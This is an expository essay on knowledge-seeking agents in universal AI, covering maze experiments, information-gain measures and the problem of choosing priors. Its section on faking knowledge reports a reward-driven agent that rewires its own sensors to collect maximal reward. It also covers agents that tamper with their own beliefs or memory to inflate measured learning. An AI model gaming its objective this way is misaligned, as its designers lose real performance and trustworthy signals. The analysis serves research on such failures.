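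The world is a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stand still, and it sees only which of the neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like any empty tile but pays a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. Walking carries a penalty of 1, and bumping into a wall a penalty of 10. The knowledge-seeking agents don't try to maximise reward, but rewards and penalties are part of the percept and so carry information. Since exact planning is infeasible, each agent samples 600 possible futures up to six steps ahead. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the percentage of reachable tiles it visited.

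Each agent played with two model classes. In the first, the agent knows the layout of the maze and how often the dispenser gives a reward, but not where the dispenser is, which gives 100 hypotheses. In the second, the agent is unsure about every tile separately, and visiting one tile gives it no information about whether another is a dispenser. The second class has too many hypotheses to list, since even a 6 by 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts. The software therefore keeps a separate estimate for each tile.

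| Agent | Unsure only where the dispenser is | Unsure about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The figures are average percentages of the maze explored after 200 steps, give or take one standard deviation.

KL-KSA comes first in both columns, but its 11-point lead in the first comes at least partly from aimless walking. Once it has found the dispenser, it knows everything that its model class leaves open, so every action has zero value for it. The software breaks ties at random, so KL-KSA wanders, while the other two agents stay on the dispenser, the only source of noise in the maze. The percentage explored is also a bad measure of knowledge here, because an agent that finds the dispenser early may have nothing left to learn after visiting half the maze.

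The second column is better evidence. After finding the dispenser, KL-KSA still has a reason to explore because it remains uncertain about the other tiles, and it had covered over 90 per cent of the maze after 100 steps. The gap between the Square and Shannon agents in this column probably reflects the planner more than the measures. The planner requires an upper limit on utility, and the Shannon measure has none. Aslanides suggests that the Shannon agent therefore seeks very improbable percepts. After 98 visits to an empty tile, the agent still assigns a probability of up to 1 per cent to the tile being a dispenser, and a percept with that probability would have a utility of 6.64 bits. It should add only 0.07 bits to the average, but a planner that uses rough samples and a guessed upper limit can easily get this wrong.

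In a separate run, Aslanides put a tile that produced random percepts next to the starting position. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched it, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored as usual. The result confirms the theory but was largely expected, since the tile was designed to trap the Square and Shannon agents.

Two results from the reward-driven agent are reasons for caution about the software. With the first model class, it collected less reward than the Square and Shannon agents, which ended up on the dispenser because it was noisy. The dispenser was also the only source of reward, but with the same prior and planner, the reward-driven agent should have done at least as well. Aslanides considered a bug, or that the planner finds noise more easily than reward. Allowing the reward-driven agent more planning made little difference, and the discrepancy remained unexplained.

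The other result is that the reward-driven agent explored more, as one would expect, under the model class that left it unsure about every tile. The two accounts agree on this but differ on reward. Aslanides found that the agent earned considerably less, because there was more to learn, whereas Aslanides and colleagues found that it earned significantly more, because it was less likely to get stuck.

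### Information gain as a means to reward

Information gain can also help an agent that has a different goal. Lattimore's *BayesExp* agent pursues reward most of the time, but it switches to KL-KSA's policy for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Leike and Hutter modified this agent so that a computer could approximate it, and proved that the modified version is weakly asymptotically optimal, with respect to reward, in all computable stochastic environments, whereas AIXI alone is not. So what KL-KSA seeks is at least useful for acting well, as one would hope knowledge to be, while watching a coin would not be.

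An agent can also explore by acting at random. The agent that Kim and Lee introduce does this with a small fixed probability. It keeps no model of its environment and instead learns to predict its own future rewards. They prove that with suitable settings it comes as close as desired to strong asymptotic optimality, provided that the set of predictors it considers includes the true one. This guarantee applies only in the limit, and the agent may take a long time to perform well. Aslanides reports that in the 2016 maze, a simple learner that acted at random one time in twenty rarely found the dispenser within 200 steps. That learner also confused tiles that looked alike, so we can't attribute its failure to random exploration alone.

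*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) compares KL-KSA's goal with other drives that don't depend on outside reward. The agent's beliefs there are about the parameters of a single model rather than a list of environments, but this makes no real difference because each setting of the parameters defines an environment. An agent with any of these drives can then use the same approximate methods to update its beliefs, which matters if it is too large to calculate them exactly.

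### Can an agent fake knowledge?

Aslanides built a maze to show how a reward-driven agent cheats. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every percept carries the largest reward the software allows, about 10^16. The agent looks for the reward dispenser as usual until it is within six steps of this tile, then goes straight to the tile and has no reason to do anything useful afterwards.

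Orseau argued to MIRI that no agent can fake knowledge like this, because it already knows whatever it would plant. This holds for these measures because every hypothesis with any weight gives the planted percept a probability of one, and so does the mixture. The weights therefore stay the same, and the entropy drop, belief shift, truth gain and Shannon measure (−log ξ(e)) are all zero. But a planted reward counts in full even though the agent expected it.

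The claim assumes that the agent knows what it is planting, but the agent could connect its sensors to a random number generator. It would then have arranged its own percepts and still be unable to predict any of them, and on the Shannon measure it would gain utility at every step. Orseau accepted that one could well regard the 2011 agent's staring at a detuned television as "self-delusion". The claim is therefore false of the Square and Shannon agents wherever real randomness is available.

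KL-KSA passes this test because it learns nothing from a generator whose probabilities it already knows. It could still make itself things to learn, for instance by carving lopsided dice and rolling them to find out how lopsided they are. What it learns about the dice may be trivial, but it is genuine knowledge. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can't keep gaining knowledge this way without limit. Its uncertainty about any dice it might carve is already part of its uncertainty about the environment, so the dice can't raise the total it expects to learn.

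Tampering with its own beliefs is a harder test. Orseau's claim is about manipulating the environment, and in the usual set-up the agent's memory lies outside the environment. In a real machine it doesn't. Suppose the agent at the lamp from the first section, with weights of 1/2 on A and B, could overwrite them with 0.99 and 0.01 without pressing the button. Both its entropy drop and its belief shift would be 0.92 bits, though it has observed nothing. By the beliefs it held before, its expected truth gain is

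1/2 × log (0.99/0.5) + 1/2 × log (0.01/0.5) = −2.33 bits

In general, if an agent replaces weights w with weights w′ without any evidence, the truth gain it should expect beforehand is −KL(w‖w′), which is never positive. Of the three measures, only the truth gain always counts against such tampering. After the change, however, the agent would estimate the same truth gain at +0.92 bits, because it would be using its new weights.

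The measures also differ when an agent forgets. Suppose the agent sees a green light, which moves its weights from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4, and then erases its memory of the light, which returns them to 1/2 and 1/2. The entropy drops are +0.19 and −0.19 bits, which cancel out. The belief shifts are 0.19 and 0.21 bits, so an agent scored on them would gain 0.40 bits for ending where it began, and could repeat this indefinitely. A designer can treat the measures as interchangeable only while nothing but Bayes' rule changes the agent's beliefs.

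Whether an agent would choose to tamper depends on which beliefs it uses to judge its plans. KL-KSA uses its current beliefs, so forgetting a fact and relearning it counts as no gain. Ring and Orseau use a similar safeguard for agents whose code the environment can rewrite. The agent's current code evaluates every future, including those in which different code is running. They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as expected, though the threat of losing its code makes it more timid.

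The safeguard relies on the agent having a true record of its history. Orseau and Ring also studied environments that can write to this record, and Orseau told MIRI that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. An agent with a falsified record would apply Bayes' rule to it correctly and conclude that it has knowledge it doesn't have.

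## What do the model class and prior settle, and what do they leave open?

Whether knowledge is objective once the model class and prior are fixed depends on which sense of "objective" is meant. An agent with a falsified memory can do all its calculations correctly, and anyone who checks them will get the same answer. Its knowledge is then objective in one ordinary sense, even though the agent is wrong about its own past.

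### Three meanings of "objective"

Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none of them reduces to another. In one sense, *procedural* objectivity, a process is objective if it gives the same outcome whoever carries it out. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test "once the key is made". Marking it takes no judgment, and two markers can't honestly arrive at different scores. Aslanides's claim about knowledge fits this sense closely. The model class and prior correspond to the key, the agent's history to the answer sheet, and a formula such as the entropy drop to the marking procedure.

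A stricter sense of objectivity requires that the value not depend on anyone's arbitrary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) describes one conception of objective properties as those that stay constant across perspectives. A room may feel hot to one visitor and cold to another, but its temperature depends on neither. A test score is not objective in this way if another examiner would have written a different answer key.

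Calling a claim objective can also mean that it is faithful to the facts. People can agree without getting the facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could settle every dispute by ruling that whoever speaks first is right.

Fixing the model class and prior secures only procedural objectivity. For the agent with weights of 0.9 on the biased coin A and 0.1 on the fair coin B, everyone must agree that the entropy drop after tails is −0.471 bits, which means the agent became less certain. But if its designer had chosen equal weights, the drop would have been +0.350 bits, and the same toss would have made the agent more certain. The entropy drop also doesn't show whether the agent got closer to the truth, since that depends on which coin it holds.

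### Relative to a prior, as velocity is to a frame

A quantity such as speed can depend on something else without being a matter of opinion. The essay *Moral Relativism*, which defends the view that right and wrong are relative to a moral framework, compares morality to motion. There is no absolute motion or rest, and an object at rest in one frame of reference may be moving in another. A passenger who walks forward at 1 m/s in a train travelling at 30 m/s has a speed of 1 m/s relative to the train and 31 m/s relative to the ground.

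Likewise, the claim that the tails reduced certainty by 0.471 bits is incomplete until one says whose prior is meant. Once an agent exists, its prior is a fact about it, like the speed of the train. The arbitrariness comes in earlier, when a designer picks the prior.

Physicists have little trouble with different frames of reference because they can convert between them and because some quantities are the same in every frame. Priors over the same hypotheses share both properties. An agent can convert a posterior from one prior to another by multiplying each weight by the new prior weight divided by the old one, then rescaling. How strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another is the same under every prior. Tails has a probability of 0.5 under B and 0.1 under A, so seeing tails multiplies the odds on B against A by five for any agent that gives both coins some weight.

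Each truth gain depends on the prior, much as each velocity depends on the frame, but the difference between the two gains does not. For the agent with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the tails are worth +1.837 bits if the coin is B and −0.485 if it is A. For the agent with equal priors, the figures are +0.737 and −1.585. The difference is 2.322 bits for both agents, which is log₂ 5.

Statisticians call the factor of five a *Bayes factor*. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, warns against relying on it too heavily. It is independent of the prior only when each hypothesis makes one definite prediction. Scientists more often compare "no effect" with "some effect". Because "some effect" covers effects of every size, the Bayes factor depends on how the prior distributes probability among them. Sprenger's example is a set of experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed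 to have found evidence of precognition. For the first experiment, critics who allowed for large effects calculated a Bayes factor of 1.64 in favour of precognition, which a standard scale classes as "anecdotal" evidence. Bem and two colleagues used a prior concentrated on small effects and got 4.94 from the same data, which the scale classes as "moderate".

Sprenger's remedy is to vary the prior and see which conclusions hold up. When the critics did this, only one of Bem's nine experiments gave stable evidence for precognition. A result that holds under many priors has a good claim to be objective in the stricter sense. This has to be checked for each result, because fixing one prior doesn't show whether the result would hold under others.

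The comparison with velocity also fails because changing an agent's prior changes its predictions and may change its actions. A physicist who switches frames still predicts the same collisions and only describes them differently.

### What else has to be chosen

The model class and prior determine the agent's weights after any history, but not which function of those weights counts as knowledge. The entropy drop and the belief shift lead to the same actions, but anyone reporting what the agent learned from the tails still has to choose one of them.

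An agent that plans ahead must also decide how much later gains matter. Aslanides and colleagues multiply each future step's utility by a discount, while *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has the agent count utility only over a finite number of steps, which may change over time. Suppose an agent can learn either half a bit now or a whole bit three steps later. If the discount is 0.9 per step, the later bit is worth 0.729 now, so the agent waits. If it is 0.7, the later bit is worth only 0.343, so the agent takes the half bit.

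Discounting does not change how much an agent has learned from a given history, so it does not affect the claim about knowledge. It does affect the agent's behaviour, and through its behaviour what it learns next. The *AIXIjs* website's statement that the class and prior completely specify a Bayesian agent's behaviour is therefore too strong, even for the reward-driven agent it describes.

If a hypothesis may stop making predictions, one must also decide how to interpret the missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of goals, including those of Orseau's Square and Shannon agents. They say that when a hypothesis's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one, the missing probability can represent either a chance that the agent dies or ignorance about what comes next. In one example,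 one action always safely gives 1 point, while another gives 2 points but has an even chance of ending everything. With step t weighted by 1/2^t, always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. But if one treats the missing probability as ignorance and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the risky action is worth 2 and becomes the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A knowledge-seeking agent that considers all programs faces the same question, since dying would end its learning.

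### Counting and grouping hypotheses

The least obvious choice is what to count as one hypothesis. Suppose the designer lists coin B twice, as B₁ and B₂, which make identical predictions, and gives each a prior weight of 0.05. The agent's predictions stay the same. After tails, A still has a weight of 0.643, and each copy of B has 0.179. But the entropy of the prior rises from 0.469 to 0.569 bits, and that of the posterior from 0.940 to 1.297, so the entropy drop changes from −0.471 to −0.728 bits.

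The extra entropy comes from not knowing which copy of B is the true one, which no observation can settle. This uncertainty is worth 1 bit but arises only if the coin is B, so weighting it by the probability of B adds 0.1 bits before the toss and 0.357 after it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) interprets the entropy that remains after a history as the expected number of bits still to be learned. That interpretation works only if the class contains no duplicates. With B listed twice, an agent that became certain its coin was fair would still have 1 bit of entropy, however many more tosses it saw.

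The belief shift is still 0.344 bits, because the weight of each copy grows by the same factor as B's did, 3.57, and their posterior weights add up to B's old posterior weight. The truth gain is unchanged for the same reason. Expected information gain, Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), is also unchanged, because the mixture is the same and the two copies have equal divergences from it and a combined weight of 0.1. The average entropy drop is still 0.86 × 0.191 − 0.14 × 0.728 = 0.062 bits, because entropy now drops by 0.191 bits after heads instead of 0.149, which offsets the larger increase after tails.

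All this assumes that the copies share B's original weight. If a designer instead gives every listed hypothesis equal weight, listing B twice raises its weight from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected gain from a toss falls from 0.147 to 0.125 bits.

Duplicates are easy to remove in principle, by treating hypotheses with the same predictions as one. Grouping is harder to handle. Aslanides remarks that the mixture ξ is itself an environment, since it gives a probability for every percept after any history. We can therefore treat a mixture as a single hypothesis, such as C, which says that someone drew the coin from a bag in which nine coins in ten are of type A and the rest are of type B. C gives heads a probability of 0.86 on the first toss and, if that lands tails, 0.757 on the second. An agent that considers A and B separately makes the same predictions for these and all later tosses. But an agent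 that considers only C is certain of it from the start, so its expected information gain is zero, even though its predictions improve with experience just as the other agent's do.

The designer has moved some of the uncertainty from expected gain to noise. Before the first toss, the agent with separate hypotheses has 0.584 bits of uncertainty about the result, of which 0.062 are expected gain and 0.522 are noise. Under C, all 0.584 bits count as noise.

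The problem remains even when the class includes every computable environment, because that class contains blends of its own members. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a lemma about combining a universal mixture with any other environment in the class. The mixture is itself in the class if a program can approximate its prior from below, so one can combine it with itself. This gives a new universal prior that puts half its weight on the old mixture and spreads the other half as before. The agent's predictions stay the same, but every expected information gain is halved. That wouldn't change the agent's choices, though blending only some of the hypotheses could.

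There may be good reasons to group hypotheses one way rather than another. If A and B are physically different coins, it is natural to want an agent that tries to find out which one it has. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* mentions that one could also measure gain a level higher, over settings that determine the agent's prior for its model's parameters. But these reasons depend on what is worth finding out, which the agent's predictions don't determine.

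### Is this kind of objectivity cheap?

A sceptic can object that almost anything is objective once enough is fixed. Two people with the same reward function and the same record of an agent's percepts must agree about its total reward, just as two people with the same scoring rule for paintings must agree about beauty. If "objective up to a choice" means only this, Aslanides could also have applied the phrase to the reward signals that knowledge was supposed to replace.

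The reply is that the claim of objectivity is comparative. Reward maximisers and knowledge seekers both need a model class and a prior, but a knowledge seeker needs a measure of knowledge instead of a supply of rewards, which leaves the designer far less to specify. The designer can choose the measure once and use it in any environment, but has to specify rewards for every possible percept and usually redo them for each new task. There are also good arguments for preferring some measures of knowledge to others, whereas no comparable argument shows that finding a dispenser should be worth 100 points. For example, the Square and Shannon measures have the flaw that agents using them will watch a random coin for ever.

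The savings are smaller than they look, though. The reward seeker uses its model class and prior only to form the mixture, and chooses the actions that do best under it, so it would act the same however its hypotheses were grouped. KL-KSA's choices also depend on the grouping. Suppose it is in the maze of 100 tiles, with the unknown coin beside it and equal priors on A and B. Looking one step ahead, it prefers the toss, from which it expects to gain 0.147 bits of information, to the nearest tile, from which it expects 0.08. If the designer blends A and B into one hypothesis, the agent expects to learn nothing from the toss and searches the maze instead, even though it expects the same percepts as before. A designer could therefore steer the agent by choosing how to group its hypotheses, almost as a teacher does with rewards.

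| Input | Bayesian reward seeker | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture over percepts | Needed | Needed |
| Grouping into hypotheses | Makes no difference | Needed |
| Discount or horizon | Needed | Needed |
| Treatment of hypotheses that stop | Needed | Needed |
| Reward for each percept | Needed | Not needed |
| Measure of knowledge | Not needed | Chosen once |

Counting every bit equally is also a value judgment. KL-KSA values a bit about a lopsided die as much as a bit about the cause of a disease. Douglas argues that rigid procedures remove the judgment of whoever applies them but keep the values of whoever designed them. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, the designer makes such judgments openly by specifying a *learning target*, which lets the agent prioritize some information over the rest.

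So the reply succeeds as a defence of the agent's autonomy, because nobody has to score its experiences as they come in. But it doesn't show that knowledge, unlike reward, is free of arbitrary choices.

### Can one agent know more than another?

With procedural objectivity, we can determine what each agent has learned relative to its own prior. People usually want to know something else, such as which of two students knows more chemistry, and that comparison requires a common standard.

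If agents share a model class, we can compare how much they know by the weight each gives to the true hypothesis. An agent's *shortfall* is the logarithm of one over that weight, so it is zero if the agent is certain of the truth. Remaining entropy would not work as a measure, because it is also zero for an agent that is certain of something false. Suppose the coin is B and both agents have seen the tails. The agent that began with 0.9 on A now gives B a weight of 0.357, a shortfall of 1.485 bits. The agent that began with equal weights gives B 0.833, a shortfall of 0.263 bits. The second agent knows more, although the first learned more from the toss (1.837 bits against 0.737) because it started with a larger shortfall.

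Applying this standard doesn't require a prior, but the judge must know the truth. If the coin is A, the ranking reverses, with shortfalls of 0.637 bits for the first agent and 2.585 for the second. A judge who doesn't know which coin it is can only average over the two cases, so the verdict depends on the judge's own beliefs. Here the judge will expect the first agent to know more if they give A a probability above about 0.39, and the second if they give it less.

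The two agents can't settle between themselves which is closer to the truth. By its own beliefs, the first expects to be ahead by 0.815 bits, and the second expects to be ahead by 0.694 bits. The lead an agent expects over another with the same hypotheses is the KL divergence of its own weights from the other's. This is never negative, so neither agent can expect the other to be closer to the truth.

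Rankings of agents by intelligence also depend on the prior. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure averages the reward an agent would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that changing the universal prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. Using a single prior for all the agents makes their scores comparable, but the ranking still depends on which prior is used.

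When two agents have different model classes, even a judge who knows the truth can't rely on their weights to compare how much they know, because the true hypothesis may be missing from one class or listed twice. An agent with two copies of B puts half as much weight on each, so it would seem 1 bit more ignorant than an agent that makes the same predictions with one copy. Comparing predictions is fairer. If the coin is B, the first agent's forecast for the next toss diverges from the true probabilities by 0.222 bits and the second's by 0.013, however either agent groups its hypotheses. But if one agent predicts the coin better and the other predicts the maze better, the result depends on how many questions the examiner asks about each.

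## Can any prior be shown to be the right one?

Every attempt so far to say how much an agent knows has depended on a prior, either the agent's or a judge's. If someone could show that one prior is correct, knowledge would be objective, rather than objective only up to a choice of prior.

Probability theory alone can't show that a prior is the right one. It requires only that an agent's weights be coherent, meaning that none is negative and they sum to one, and that they change by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The *problem of the priors* is the question of what else, if anything, should govern the weights an agent starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Most people would now be more confident that the next one will be black, but the two requirements also allow their confidence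 to fall. For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.1 to "the first hundred ravens I see will be black and the rest white" and 0.9 to "each raven is black or white at random". It would start out 45 per cent confident that raven 101 will be black. After seeing a hundred black ravens, it could meet both requirements and be almost certain that the next will be white.

### Opinion or information

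*Subjective* Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti took a probability to be the actual belief of a particular person, and gave up looking for a rational criterion that would fix it uniquely. He thought this made Bayes' rule more secure against critics who asked whether prior probabilities exist and how anyone could know them, since people can hardly fail to know their own opinions. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces a 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared objective probability to phlogiston, fairies and witches.

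Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, built on de Finetti's work but was more tentative. He believed that decisions contain an element about which, as with taste, "there is no disputing", but admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He held that until somebody demonstrates otherwise, we must be prepared to find that reasoning doesn't bring complete agreement.

The usual objection to this view is that it accepts any prior. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and Galavotti, who say that physicists and forensic scientists in particular share this suspicion. Some subjectivists answer that Bayes' rule is like deductive logic, which determines what follows from premises but doesn't supply them. Aslanides's claim about knowledge fits this picture well, since the amount an agent has learned follows from its prior and its history much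 as a theorem follows from axioms. But deriving a theorem from axioms that somebody chose doesn't show that the theorem is true.

Chloé de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, defends a radical subjectivism on which no coherent belief about the unobserved is better justified than any other. De Canson accepts that nobody is therefore justified in being confident that bread will go on nourishing people, and thinks that even de Finetti shied away from this view. One of de Canson's arguments matters even if one rejects that conclusion. It holds that if an agent follows Bayes' rule, whatever justifies its beliefs at one time justifies them at every other time, so the problem of the priors is the old problem of induction. If that is right, saying that knowledge is objective "up to a choice of prior" leaves open nearly everything in dispute about learning from experience.

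*Objective* Bayesians think that rationality requires more than coherence. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes objected that Savage's view lets two people with the same relevant information assign different probabilities, and said that such personal probabilities belong to psychology. He agreed that a prior is subjective in that it describes a state of knowledge, but he wanted it to be independent of the user's personality. This extends procedural objectivity to the choice of prior, since a fixed method would turn information into a prior, just as Bayes' rule turns a prior and an observation into a posterior.

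Jaynes's basic requirement is that the same information should lead to the same prior. This can determine a prior when two problems look different but contain the same information. Suppose someone has hidden a ball under one of three cups, and an agent knows nothing else. Swapping the cups' labels doesn't change what the agent knows, so its prior should stay the same after any swap. The only prior that does so gives each cup a probability of 1/3.

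The University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* lists the three norms of a more recent version by the philosopher Jon Williamson. Beliefs should be probabilities, they should fit the evidence about objective chances, and they should otherwise be equivocal, which means staying away from 0 and 1 unless the other norms force them there. The agent that holds either coin A or the fair coin B knows that the chance of heads is 0.9 or 0.5, so the second norm allows any degree of belief in heads from 0.5 to 0.9. Applying the third norm to the next toss alone then gives 0.5, whereas a Bayesian with equal priors on the two coins would say 0.7.

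Williamson is modest about what his norms achieve. A review for the Mathematical Association of America quotes his 2010 book, where he writes that probabilities "are not always fully determined" and that, where they are, evidence alone does not determine them. His agent applies the norms afresh whenever its evidence grows, instead of updating by Bayes' rule. One could still compare its beliefs before and after an observation, but the three measures of learning would no longer be guaranteed to agree on average, because the proof relies on Bayes' rule. According to *Invariant Equivocation*, objective Bayesians also disagree about what makes a belief as equivocal as possible, with Williamson and Masterton giving different accounts.

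### Equal weights

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the *principle of indifference*. If there is no reason to favour any of n possibilities, each gets a weight of 1/n. For a die with six similar faces this gives 1/6, which few people would question. But the rule can give conflicting answers when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, we know only that a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If equal intervals of length get equal weights, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. But the area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and a side under 2 means an area under 4. If equal intervals of area get equal weights, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5.

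The discrepancy carries over to measures of knowledge. If someone learns that the side is under 2 centimetres, their belief shift is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of what they learned. This is 1.585 bits if their prior was uniform over length and 2.322 bits if it was uniform over area.

Roger White, a philosopher who defends the principle of indifference, replies that the mistake is in the judgments people apply it to, because the conflict arises even without probabilities. If the evidence supports equal ranges of length equally, it supports a square having a side of 1 to 2 centimetres exactly as strongly as a side of 2 to 3, and hence an area of 1 to 4 square centimetres exactly as strongly as 4 to 9. If it also supports equal ranges of area equally, it supports an area of 1 to 4 exactly as strongly as 4 to 7. It would then have to support 4 to 7 exactly as strongly as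 4 to 9, even though the second range includes all of the first and is wider. At least one of the two symmetry judgments must therefore be wrong. This may save the principle, but a designer who needs a prior still has to find out which judgment to give up.

De Finetti concluded instead that a uniform prior is as definite an opinion as any other. Adopting one out of ignorance is like believing the temperature is zero because you don't know what it is, and zero Celsius isn't zero Fahrenheit. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, John Norton (2006) argues that complete ignorance can't be represented by a probability distribution. Someone completely ignorant would believe a possibility to the same degree as each of its parts. They would be exactly as confident that the side is under 3 centimetres as that it is under 2, or that it is between 2 and 3. Probabilities can't behave like this, because those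 of the last two possibilities must add up to that of the first.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to show that a famous puzzle of this kind has a single answer. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If every distance between the chord and the centre is equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because the long chords are those that pass within half a radius of the centre. If the ends of the chord are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because with one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the opposite third of the circumference. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter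 of the area.

Jaynes imagined long straws falling onto the circle. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has an answer at all, the answer can't depend on them. Requiring the same distribution of straws on a slightly smaller circle rules out 1/3, and requiring it on a circle slightly to one side rules out 1/4, which leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then stood and tossed broom straws at a 5-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched this solution's predictions. Any other distribution of lengths would have to vary from one circle to the next, and producing it would take more skill than anyone has at tossing straws.

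The experiment is good evidence about tossed straws, but it doesn't show what to believe about a chord when one has no idea what produced it. The chord could just as well join two points that a machine picked on the circumference by spinning a pointer twice, which gives 1/3. The physicist Alon Drory, whose paper is discussed in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015), even argues that all three answers follow from the symmetries of rotation, scale and position that Jaynes used. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel finds exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to distinguish several problems that Bertrand treated as one, and the other, which Jaynes followed, is to show that there is one well-posed problem. He argues that the main attempt at the first, by Louis Marinoff, fails.

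Universal agents can't be indifferent for a simpler reason, since equal weights on infinitely many hypotheses can't sum to one. Priors based on program length are attractive partly because they avoid this problem by favouring some hypotheses over others.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes proposed a more general rule for cases where an agent does have some information. Among all the distributions that fit the information, it should choose the one with the greatest entropy, because that one assumes the least. If the agent knows only that some quantity f(x) has the average value F, the rule gives

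p(x) = exp[λ f(x)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and λ is the number that makes the average come out at F. Suppose the agent knows only that a die's throws average 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have that average. The rule picks the one in which each number is about 1.45 times as likely as the number below it, from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

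The rule removes the choice between distributions that fit the same information, but the information must be *testable*, meaning that one can check whether any proposed prior agrees with it. Jaynes's example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might be greater than 100. Above all, the rule needs a list of possibilities. If nothing else is known, it gives them all equal weights, so it has the same problem as indifference when a designer lists coin B twice.

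For a continuous quantity there is no list. The agent must instead maximise

−∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

where m(x) says how densely the possibilities lie along the scale. Jaynes saw the difficulty, which is that with no other information the solution is m(x) itself, apart from a constant factor. In other words, one has to know the prior for complete ignorance before one can use the rule to find it.

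Jaynes thought the rule might be the final solution for lists, but the two-coin example shows that the prior can still depend on which list one uses. Maximising the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which coin it holds gives each coin a weight of 0.5. But the agent is also unsure how the toss will land, so one could just as well maximise the entropy over the four combinations of coin and result. That entropy is the entropy of the weights plus the average noise, and since the fair coin is noisier, the weight of A falls to 0.409. If the list covers the results of ten tosses, the weight of A falls to 0.025. The agent would then begin almost certain that it holds the fair coin, only because a fair coin can produce more varied results.

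Even a prior that correctly reflects the agent's information can lead to bad predictions. Jaynes considered the rule of maximising entropy most useful when this happens, because the failure suggests that a constraint is missing. In 1900, the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs's method, which amounts to the same rule, was giving wrong values for heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, so the failure was an early hint of quantum theory. Jaynes's argument supports the rule as a research tool, but it also implies that the right prior for an agent's information may be far from the truth.

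### Priors that depend on the experiment

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed that when a quantity x is positive and nothing else is known about it, its prior density should be proportional to 1/x. This removes the paradox of the square. The probability that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres, given that it is between 1 and 4, is ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 1/2. For the area, the same rule gives ln 4 ÷ ln 16, which is also 1/2.

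Jeffreys also had a general rule. Suppose the hypotheses differ in the value of one number θ, such as a coin's probability of heads. The *Jeffreys prior* is

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as θ changes. The prior therefore gives more weight to regions where small differences in θ are easy to detect. If one describes the same hypotheses by a different number φ, the Fisher information changes by the factor (dθ/dφ)². Its square root changes by the factor that any density must when its variable changes, so every hypothesis keeps its weight.

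This removes the choice between length and area, but the rule requires a description of how the data arise, and different measuring instruments lead to the same three answers as before. If an agent will measure the square with a ruler whose errors are the same size at every length, the Jeffreys prior is uniform in length and the answer is 1/3. If the instrument measures area with errors of constant size, the answer is 1/5, and if the errors are a constant percentage, it is 1/2.

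Two agents each see 3 heads and 9 tails from a coin whose bias they don't know. The first had planned to toss it twelve times, and the second had planned to stop at the third head. Jeffreys priors depend on the plan, so the first agent gives heads a probability of 0.269 on the next toss and the second gives it 0.240. It is hard to see why an agent's plan for when to stop should be evidence about the coin's bias.

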